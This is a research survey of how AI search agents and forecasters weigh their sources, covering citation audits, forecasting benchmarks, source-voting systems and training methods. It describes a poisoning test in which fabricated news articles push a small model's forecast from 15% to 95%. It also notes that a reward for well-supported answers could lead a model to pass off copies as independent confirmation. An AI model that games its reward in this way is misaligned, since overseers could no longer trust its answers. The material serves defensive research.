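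Some failures at the first layer may also be formatting errors. In 74 of 256 cases in a related trial, the reasoning of the small model Qwen3-4B included a plan to cite its sources, but its output contained a citation in only eight of those 74.

The test is also difficult to automate. Zhao and colleagues built 1,160 further cases, using stronger models and human experts to determine the correct path through the layers. Open-weight models without special training identified the correct outcome in 22% to 87% of these cases. A later section covers the reward model that the researchers trained to apply the test.

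### What audits cannot show

Audits show which pages a product cites, but usually not why. In Seo and colleagues' data, models from the same company usually used similarly suitable sites, and the company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation between models. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18% of the pages it cited, compared with 34% for the version without reasoning, but their rates of using unsuitable sites differed by less than 2 percentage points.

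This suggests that the search engine determines the choice of sites, and that the model mainly affects how faithfully the answer uses them. But the data cover only five companies, too few to separate the effect of a company's search engine from the effect of how it trains its models. Seo and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage causes the failures, and that finding out would take an experiment with access to search systems the companies keep closed.

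Jin and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with two DeepSeek models, neither of which has its own search engine. For the model without reasoning, replacing a low-ranked search tool (Tavily) with a higher-ranked one (Gensee) raised the average score of the cited pages from 70 to 76. For the reasoning model, the same change lowered the score from 76 to 74. In one shopping case, the reasoning model searched again because Tavily's results missed some of the user's requirements. A reasoning model may therefore make up for a weak search tool, in which case the pages that appear depend on both the model and the tool.

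Researchers can trace errors in more detail in open-source systems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three research systems in which several agents pass material to one another, comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agents that take notes on search results made mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences, while the main agent, which assembles the report, did so in 31%. Yet 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, so fixing the note-taking agents, despite their higher error rate, would have left most of those errors in place.

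That study traced unsupported statements and missing citations. To trace the use of a weak source in the same way, researchers would also need to know which better pages the search returned but the agent did not use.

An audit also cannot show whether better sources would have changed the answer. On a question about fish oil and vitamin A, all ten models that Seo and colleagues studied reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented 80% to 100% of them. Better sources would have made the answer easier to check but probably would not have changed the conclusion.

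The Yuanbao audit cannot show whether answers that rest on one evidence root are wrong more often either, because it includes only correct answers. To find out, researchers would have to apply the six layers to incorrect answers too.

Jin and colleagues compare the quality of the cited pages with the quality of the answers and conclude that page quality strongly affects answer quality. On 20 questions that required several steps of research, GPT-5 had the most correct answers and cited the best pages overall. But a more capable model may be better at both finding pages and reasoning about them, so GPT-5 could have led on both measures even if the quality of the pages made no difference. GPT-4o cited better pages than five of the other eight systems but had the fewest correct answers.

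A better test is to change the pages and keep the model and the question the same. Yao and colleagues did this in their filtering experiment, and pages from more authoritative sites improved the answers, at least on subjects where other sites are often misleading.

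## What source weighting does to AI forecasts

Forecasting questions eventually get an answer, so researchers can measure how much a source improves or worsens a forecast. They give a model the same questions with and without news articles, or with and without a market price, and compare the Brier scores.

### How good AI forecasters are now

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters,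 including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A system from Cassi AI came first.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about statistical series such as share prices. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters on these questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and are often about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

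The human baseline, however, dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Most AI systems answered later questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tests people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' into another. The bot team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The teams were almost level, but nine of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had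 scored −20.03. Developers have released stronger models since both tests.

### Market prices as a source

A prediction market's price reflects what many traders have read, so it can be a forecaster's most valuable source. It can also hide poor judgment, because a system can score well just by repeating the price. Each market question in ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

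The institute ran its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus compared the results with the score for repeating the price unchanged. ForecastBench reports scores on an index where higher is better:

index = (1 − √B) × 100

B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The last column of the table shows each index score converted back to B.

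| Forecaster | Index | Brier score (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Repeats the price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time. With it they improved greatly, but they adjusted the price in ways that made their forecasts worse on average than if they had repeated it. They therefore gave too little weight to the best source they had. The superforecasters also saw the price and improved on it, so repeating it is not the best possible policy.

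Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt.

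*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that nobody has checked whether the top systems mostly repeat market prices. It notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. In explaining one of its forecasts, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based information.

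In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of market prices from the effect of news. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. On 100 events, they gave models news articles and market prices, only one of the two, or neither. Models did best with both and worst with neither, but they did only slightly worse with prices alone than with both. Adding the news still made forecast quality more consistent. On the full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5, given both, scored 0.184, about the same as the market's 0.187.

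News may add little to a market price because traders have already read it. A model that treats the two as separate evidence will then count the same information twice. Yang and colleagues describe a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, for which the models received ten articles and a market price of 74% for a Madrid win. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the probability to 79%, citing the agreement between experts, betting odds and the market. GPT-4o, given the same material, lowered it to 70%.

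Four of the ten articles were betting previews or pages of odds, and two of those had the same headline in different editions of Sporting News. Bookmakers' odds and a prediction market's price are based on largely the same information, so their agreement was a poor reason for a forecast above 74%.

### When reading news helps

Strong models benefit from news when they can choose what to read. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, dating from March to June 2026. Twelve models forecast each event at several dates, with and without tools for searching 18.8 million news articles, reading their full text and running code. The models never saw the market price.

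| Forecaster | Brier score without tools | Brier score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 |

These scores add up the squared errors for all of a question's possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with the other Brier scores in this section. Tools improved the scores of all 12 models, including the seven not shown. The average score also improved more from one forecast date to the next when more new evidence had appeared, by 0.071 with the most new evidence and 0.007 with the least.

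From the first third of an event to the last, however, the market's score improved by 0.159, while the models' average improved by 0.064. Traders may have had information that was missing from the archive, but the models also differed in how much they took from it. Those that noted more of the new evidence tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). The number of searches was less strongly correlated with improvement (0.31), though with only 12 models, the difference between those correlations could be chance. Carrying a notebook of evidence from one date to the next, as AlphaBet's agent does, improved the scores of only six of the 12.

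Some features of the test favour news. Ye and colleagues kept only events with enough relevant evidence in the archive. They also removed near-identical articles, so the models had fewer reprints to double count. Most of the articles' dates came from publishers' labels, and a wrong label can let a model read about an outcome it is supposed to forecast. Lu and Zhang found labels ranging from 1995 to 2029 in a similar archive, and instead used the date on which software had collected each page. Ye and colleagues did screen for articles that gave away the outcome, so leaks probably explain little of the gain.

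News helped much less when models could not choose it. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four older models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten snippets from a news search. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
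| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Only GPT-5 improved overall, from 63% to 66% accuracy, and its accuracy did not fall on any subject.

Accuracy is a cruder measure than the Brier score, but some of the Brier scores that Karkar and Chopra report cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly without news. If its probabilities were on the same side of 50% as its answers, its Brier score could be at most 0.34, but the reported score is 0.40. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and a "confidence", so a model that was 85% confident in "no" may have been scored as giving "yes" an 85% chance.

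The models' explanations show how news misled them. One question was whether American tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from April and May that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. Karkar and Chopra say the model gave too much weight to rumours. The headlines were about a possible rise to 150%, but the question required a tariff above 150% to be in force by the deadline.

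In another case, the model gave too much weight to recent news. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, it answered "no" without news. After reading about "record highs" and analysts' higher targets, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.54. The index did not reach that level, but 54% is close to a coin toss, so the outcome alone is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. The reasoning is a better basis for judging it, because the index's current level already reflected the good news in those headlines, and they gave little reason to expect a further rise.

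News can change how a model interprets a question. Asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March, a model first took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered "yes". After the search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it changed its answer to "no". Those pages may have been reliable about the trucking show. Karkar and Chopra do not report how often each kind of error occurred.

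Yang and colleagues found a related problem with events from before the models' training data ended. Search results tended to worsen the models' answers about the events they remembered least well, such as a politician's approval rating on a particular day. The researchers suspect that pages with several similar numbers and dates confused the models.

They also tried to show that source quality matters by comparing forecasts of Bitcoin's price for 4 July and 9 July. They describe the sources for 4 July as poor and those for 9 July as better. They write that the sources harmed the 4 July forecast and improved the 9 July one, but the description of their chart reverses this. The sources for 9 July also include a price prediction for 12 July, which may have been written after the event. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether source quality matters.

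### Small models that read coverage as a "yes"

Lu and Zhang measured how news affected much weaker forecasters. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and an archive of 17.4 million articles. Their forecasters, built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, followed the usual pipeline.

Only 15% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts were far higher. The cost of this bias can be separated from the rest of the Brier score:

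Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of the errors

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to Lu and Zhang's results.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Part due to bias | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, with news and a cautious prompt | 39% | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
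| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| Always answers 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

News raised Qwen's Brier score by 0.091, and an increase in bias accounts for 0.083 of that. Qwen gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that did not 72% of the time with news and 71% without, so the articles did contain some useful information. But Qwen seems to have taken coverage itself as a sign that the event would happen. Even articles written to give equal weight to both sides raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the forecaster.

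All of these forecasters did worse than one that always answered 15%, though nobody could have known in advance to choose that exact figure. Market prices scored 0.074, which shows that much better forecasts were possible.

The cautious prompt told Qwen that most such questions resolve "no", that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that it should be sceptical of single-source reports. Qwen's score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the prompt, because this version also used a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five articles instead of ten. The result was still worse than Qwen's score with no news.

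In Lu and Zhang's test with fabricated articles, five articles supporting a "yes" raised the average forecast by 0.215 when attributed to major wire services, 0.212 when attributed to obscure sites and 0.214 when attributed to the archive's most frequent publishers. The named source therefore had almost no effect on the forecast, perhaps because the summaries had already dropped the publishers' names.

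The relevance filter did not protect the forecaster from fabricated articles, which scored an average of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real ones. A stricter filter improved forecasts based on real news but left the forecaster more exposed to fabricated articles, because it removed more of the real ones.

Selecting sources by publisher did little for ordinary forecasts. When Lu and Zhang kept only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers, Qwen's score with real news went from 0.250 to 0.248. Such a filter can exclude fabricated articles from unknown sites if the system can verify who published each page, but it can't correct a model that treats any relevant article as a reason to say "yes".

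### How five articles overrode a base rate

One question was whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would be insolvent in 2025. The market probability was 9%, and Tether did not become insolvent. Qwen's forecast rose from 15% with real news alone to 95% when five fabricated articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings were added. In its reasoning, Qwen described the articles as "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly gave less weight to the base rate.

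Bayes' rule shows how much Qwen trusted the articles. Moving from a probability of 15% (odds of 3 to 17) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) takes a likelihood ratio of about 108. Even if such articles were certain to appear when the company was insolvent, they would have to appear less than 1% of the time when it was solvent to justify that change.

That is a strong assumption about a company in a business that attracts rumours. If similar stories appeared one time in ten about a solvent company, the ratio would be at most 10 and the probability at most 64%. If they appeared one time in three, the probability would be at most 35%.

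A model could also reach 95% without trusting any single article very much. Five independent reports with a likelihood ratio of only 2.55 each would be enough, because together they multiply the odds by about 108. If all five relied on the same underlying evidence, the correct probability would be 31%. The case does not show which of these errors Qwen made.

A human forecaster who believed the articles would also have raised the probability a great deal. But a careful forecaster would have looked for the regulators' own statements first, which Qwen couldn't do because it had to forecast from whatever the search returned.

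Lu and Zhang also found bad forecasts where genuine coverage pointed to the wrong outcome, including reports of an apology letter from Ukraine's President Zelensky to President Trump. They suggest that the model treats any relevant report as strong evidence. Fabricated articles make this easy to see because the experimenter controls their content.

### Why stronger forecasters may do better

Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical, and there is some evidence for this. GPT-6 Sol consistently followed the source with the better track record in Zhang and colleagues' invented cases, and tools improved every model in *Forecast-Dojo*. A research agent can also trace a report to the original document, which Lu and Zhang's forecasters could not do.

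The two forecasting experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the models' ability. In *Forecast-Dojo*, 190 of the 230 events had several possible outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a model biased towards "yes" couldn't raise all of them at once. Almost all of Lu and Zhang's questions were more likely to resolve "no", so the same bias made forecasts much worse. A strong model might therefore still have the bias without it showing in *Forecast-Dojo*'s results.

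Lu and Zhang also mention an earlier study in which advanced research agents read a fake news site and were sometimes misled. The study covered only five scenarios, too few to estimate how often agents are misled.

### One forecast per document

Lu and Zhang tested a version of the pipeline in which Qwen made a separate forecast from each article and another with no article, rather than one forecast from all the articles together. The system then took the median. This improved Qwen's Brier score with real news from 0.250 to 0.222, because a large number of articles could no longer push the forecast up together. The score was still worse than the 0.159 Qwen got with no news.

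The method also made a single fabricated article much less influential. It protected less well against five, because they outnumbered the real articles and the median follows the majority.

In the earlier example, an event has a prior probability of 10%, and each honest report alone justifies a forecast of 31%. With three such reports, the method's separate forecasts are 10%, 31%, 31% and 31%, so the median is 31%. That is correct if the reports are copies, but three independent reports justify 88%. The method in effect assumes that agreement between reports adds no evidence. Like the count-once instruction, it would help a forecaster such as Qwen but harm one that already combines reports well.

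### What leading systems do with sources

Little is public about how the best forecasting systems weigh their sources. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. The description does not include a check on whether the sources are reliable.

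GreeneiBot2, which won the Metaculus tournament, combines several search services. It also takes screenshots of the pages that will determine a question's outcome and has a model read them. This is a form of source weighting, since it sends the system directly to those pages.

Metaculus runs its own bots with a standard prompt that contains a news summary but no instructions about sources. The prompt includes an instruction to state what will happen if nothing changes, and a reminder that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight. Such an instruction could protect against the error in the Tether case even if a model can't tell a good source from a bad one. Only one of these bots, which used GPT-5.1, reached the tournament's top 20.

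Combining forecasts can hide a bot's poor judgment of its sources, much as a market price can. Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of all 173 bots did clearly worse than the small teams. But combining forecasts cannot remove an error that they share, and some of the bots used the same source. GreeneiBot2 used the news service AskNews, as did Metaculus's best bot and the best open-source entry.

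Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the design of 42 bots with their scores. Bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to do better (a correlation of 0.34), which fits the evidence on market prices. Using more research services was less correlated with accuracy (0.19), and explicitly estimating base rates was almost uncorrelated with it (0.02). None of the 33 design features had a statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. The features also didn't include whether a bot judged the reliability of what it read.

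The missing experiment is to give a strong forecaster the same resolved questions several times, with sources of different quality each time, and compare the Brier scores. *Forecast-Dojo* would make this fairly easy, because it can replay the same date with a different set of articles.

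## Training and designing systems to weigh sources better

Developers can change how a system weighs its sources with or without training the model. Without training, they can put weighting rules in the prompt or filter sources by authority. Two more elaborate options are to estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources and to have a model write a background check on the source's publisher.

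### Letting sources vote

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built RA-RAG, a retrieval-augmented system in which each source gets a weighted vote. It starts with a set of fact-checking questions, and nobody has to supply the answers. A model answers each question separately from each source's documents, or replies "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The system then repeats two steps until the weights settle:

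1. Each source votes for its answer with its current weight, which starts at 1. The answer with the most weight wins.
2. The system estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that matched the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know". The source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.

A source that picks at random from N possible answers is right 1/N of the time, and the formula gives it a weight of zero.

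When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

One test question asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. The correct answer was November 2017. Of six sources, one gave that date, two gave November 2018, and three gave no answer, so a simple majority vote chose the wrong date. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the correct source at 89% and that of the two incorrect sources at 26% and 32%. It therefore gave November 2017 a weight of 4.34 and November 2018 a combined weight of 1.48 (0.56 plus 0.92), and chose the correct date.

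Weighting sources by reliability matters most when many of them are bad. In one experiment, seven of nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the other two 90% of the time. RA-RAG answered 56% of the questions correctly, as many as a version given the true reliabilities, while a majority vote got 33%. With only one bad source among the nine, RA-RAG and the majority vote both got 74%.

The system could find two good sources among seven bad ones by looking at agreement because of how the researchers had built the test. Each bad source independently picked one of nine wrong answers, so the wrong answers were scattered while the right ones coincided.

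Copying between sources reverses this. Suppose five sources answer ten questions. A and B each get nine right and make different mistakes. C, D and E all reprint the same agency's stories, so they give identical answers, and only four of those are right. A and B also get those four right, and their mistakes don't match any made by C, D and E.

| Source | Answers that are right | Answers that match the first vote | New weight |
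|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 |
| C, D and E | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 each |

The three copies win every question in the first round by at least three votes to two. In the second round, they have a combined weight of 12 against 2, so further rounds cannot correct the error. RA-RAG would rate the copies as always right and its two best sources as usually wrong. If C, D and E had made separate mistakes, A and B would have outvoted them on the eight questions that both answered correctly. A system that uses this method therefore has to group sources by evidence root before counting their votes.

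The model's own memory can also act as a shared source. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B still gave the correct answer 26% of the time, so a worthless source could get credit for what the model remembered. RA-RAG has a filter that changes an answer to "I don't know" if the documents do not support it. In a test with four bad sources that rarely had relevant documents, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 54% to 49%.

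Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news social media account by checking each claim against Google News results. The estimates were 18%, 54% and 66%, close to the actual figures of 16%, 61% and 74%. But the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the news results may well have included fact-checks of the same claims. PolitiFact also selects claims that seem to need checking, so these figures don't show how reliable the politicians are in general.

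### Background checks on publishers

A media background check is a short text about who owns and funds an outlet, its political leanings and its record with fact-checkers. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed having language models write them. For *MEDIAREF* (2026), Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets so that researchers could test models on the same material. The model first drafts a check from what it learned in training, then revises it as it receives passages from the documents.

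The researchers compared the results with checks written by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check. Each of the eight models reproduced less than 30% of the volunteers' facts, and access to the documents raised that share by at most about 3 percentage points. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better. Some of the facts, such as an outlet's usual audience, have little to do with reliability.

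The method has a more basic problem with outlets that few people write about. For 71% of the 34 local news outlets in the sample, the background check scored at most 1 out of 3 for how much it would help a reader judge credibility. One model's check of *The Jackson Sun*, a local newspaper, included the statement that there was no public record of failed fact-checks. This is almost no evidence of reliability if fact-checkers have never examined the outlet, though it would be a good sign for one they watch closely. An intelligence officer would rate an unexamined paper F, which means "reliability cannot be judged".

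Software can lose this distinction when it turns a text into a number. One version of the system that Ge and colleagues tested marks an outlet's background as missing if Media Bias/Fact Check has not rated it. In an extended version, a model writes a background check for the unrated outlet and converts it into a credibility score. An outlet could then get a mediocre score only because nobody has written about it.

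Careful background checks can also seem unhelpful. In 8 of the 27 GPT-5 mini checks that the researchers read, the model wrote about what the evidence did or did not prove. In one, for instance, it wrote that a list of Democratic candidates and endorsers did not show that the news site *Source New Mexico* had a partisan slant. But of the four models compared, GPT-5 mini got the lowest ratings for informativeness, and its checks were by far the longest.

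### Training on credibility labels

Information about a source helps only if the model uses it, and in the experiments with track records, several models identified the better source but did not favour it. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train models to use such information. According to Hwang and colleagues, the paper's method labels each document as having high or low credibility, based on its source's reputation, and includes the label in the prompt.

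This kind of training teaches a model to respond to labels, but somebody has to assign the labels correctly. Hwang and colleagues object that a source's reputation may not match its reliability, and that obscure sources have no reputation. Two labels are also too few for a forecaster, which needs to distinguish a source that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 95%.

### Training on exact Bayesian answers

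To teach a model how much a report should change a probability, researchers need cases where they can calculate the right answer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three new flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The assistant has to infer the user's preferences about price, duration, departure time and stops, which stay the same throughout.

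In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to recommend flights. They trained the first on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule, and the second on the flights the user actually preferred. The first copy chose the same flight as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the second 69%.

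This measure favours the first copy, which had trained on exactly those recommendations. But the first copy's uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the second copy. When the first copy disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The second copy gave them 48% and 26%.

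True answers were worse training material than a program's guesses, some of which were wrong, because a model could sometimes reach the true answer only by luck. Suppose a user first picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the earliest, so nobody can tell which feature mattered. If the user then picks another early flight over a cheaper one, training on that choice teaches the model to favour early flights before the evidence points that way. The program's recommendation reflects only what the evidence supported. With enough examples the luck would average out, so the result probably reflects how quickly a model learns from each kind of answer.

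*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reports from several sources of varying quality, which the flight task does not have. Each case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. The prompt gives a prior probability, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and a set of reports. It labels each report as either a new observation or a relay, which repeats an earlier one.

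The correct answer takes into account that a short record leaves a source's reliability uncertain. Take a source that was right seven times out of eight. By Laplace's rule, its next observation has an 80% chance of being right, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three other reports relay that observation, the ratio is still 4. If the source makes a second, separate observation and again reports "yes", the ratio for the two together is

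(8/10 × 9/11) / (2/10 × 3/11) = 12

It is less than 4 × 4 = 16 because both observations depend on the same uncertain reliability. If the first observation was wrong, the source is probably less reliable than its record suggested, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models on 4,000 sets of cases, each containing several versions of the same story. In the simpler form of training, the models learned the correct probabilities for seven versions. In the fuller form, they also learned how the versions should relate to one another: relays alone should not change the probability, a new observation should have the same effect however many relays came before it, and the order of the reports should not matter.

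| Model and measure (log-odds) | Simpler training | Fuller training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: average change after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B: error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4-mini: average change after eight relays | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Phi-4-mini: error in the response to new evidence | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A change of 1.01 in log-odds can move a probability from 50% to 73%, while a change of 0.09 moves it only to 52%. The correct change after eight relays is zero. In a separate test of how the models responded to a single new observation, errors were about the same after both forms of training, so the models had not become less responsive to evidence in general. The count-once instruction, by contrast, led some models to disregard good evidence.

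However, the comparison was uneven because none of the seven versions in the simpler training contained relays, so those models had never been trained on copies. Training on the correct probabilities for versions with relays might have produced much of the same improvement.

The cases are also simpler than real news. The prompt always gives the correct provenance of every report. Huang and colleagues treat discovering provenance as a separate problem and cite 2009 work by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, who infer copying from agreement between sources and from their update histories. Real reports can also partly overlap, which this training does not cover.

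### Rewarding well-supported answers

Researchers can score how well an answer uses its documents, even though they cannot calculate a correct probability for most real questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to apply their six-layer test. The model labels each answer with the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it passes all six.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, initially gave the correct label in 38.3% of the 1,160 test cases. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning, using only examples in which the larger model reached the right verdict, raised this to 54.7%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, then raised it to 83.9%. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger model without this training, did slightly better, at 86.6%, but wrote about six times as much text per judgment. The extra text matters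 because training a search agent can require hundreds of thousands of judgments.

The researchers had to construct most of their training examples because ordinary answers seldom get far enough to provide practice with the later layers. Training the reward model on ordinary answers instead lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Qwen3-8B.

They then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better-supported answers. The documents were fixed, so the model could change only how it used them. The reward rose with the label and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in that training, judged Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after the training.

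| Layer at which the answer failed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2. Several sources | 42 | 4 |
| 3. Independence | 123 | 172 |
| 4. Conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Attribution or consensus | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Weighing | 20 | 33 |
| Passed every layer | 25 | 50 |

With training, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that passed every layer doubled, but only from 4.9% to 9.8%. Most of the improvement came from the first two layers, where the number of answers that failed for lack of a relevant citation or a second supporting document fell from 228 to 24. If the answers that passed those two layers had failed the later ones at the same rates as before training, the average label would still have risen to 4.02.

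Training made the model somewhat better at finding independent support. Of the answers that reached the third layer, 43% failed it before training and 35% afterwards. The number of failures rose only because more answers reached that layer. The model therefore learned mainly to cite several documents and, to a much smaller extent, to check where they came from.

The reward could also encourage a model to present copies as independent confirmation. If all the documents on a question share one evidence root, an honest answer cannot get a label above 3, but a dishonest one could score higher if the reward model does not detect the copies. Zhao and colleagues describe checking for this by looking separately at questions whose documents share a root, but they do not report the result. They claim only that the answers were better supported, and did not test whether they became more accurate.

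### Why correct answers are not enough

Most search agents learn from a simpler reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of four answers to one question, all of which correctly give the year as 1945. The first cites two independent sources, the second cites three copies of one source, the third leaves out a document that disagrees, and the fourth cites a document that contradicts the answer. All four get the same reward, so training does not favour the first.

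An agent may reach the right answer by luck, or through a bad habit that usually works. An agent that believes any claim it finds on three pages will do well if most repeated claims are true. Training that rewards right answers will then strengthen the habit, and the agent will fail when several outlets copy a false report.

A forecaster that gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also gains nothing by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 99% chance, because its best answer is "yes" whenever an event is more likely than not. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward is not a proper scoring rule, which would give the best expected score for an honest probability, and predicts that the reward will produce overconfident models.

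In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the negative Brier score as the reward, so more accurate forecasts earned more. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that gives copied reports too much weight will, on average, earn less. In principle, this reward can teach a model to weigh sources even if nobody labels them.

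The lesson can take a long time to learn, however, because outcomes are noisy. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability b, and a forecaster's weighting mistake leads it to a probability that is d too high or too low. On average, the mistake adds d² to its Brier score, but the effect on any one question varies much more than that. For the average loss to be twice its standard error, the forecaster needs about

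16 × b(1 − b) / d²

questions on which it makes the same mistake. In the earlier example with one report and two copies, the correct probability was 31%, and a forecaster who took the copies for independent reports said 88%. About 11 such questions would expose the error. If the forecaster says 41% instead, it takes about 340. A research team that trains on a thousand events may have very few in which a particular kind of source misleads in a particular way.

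### How the training itself can distort forecasts

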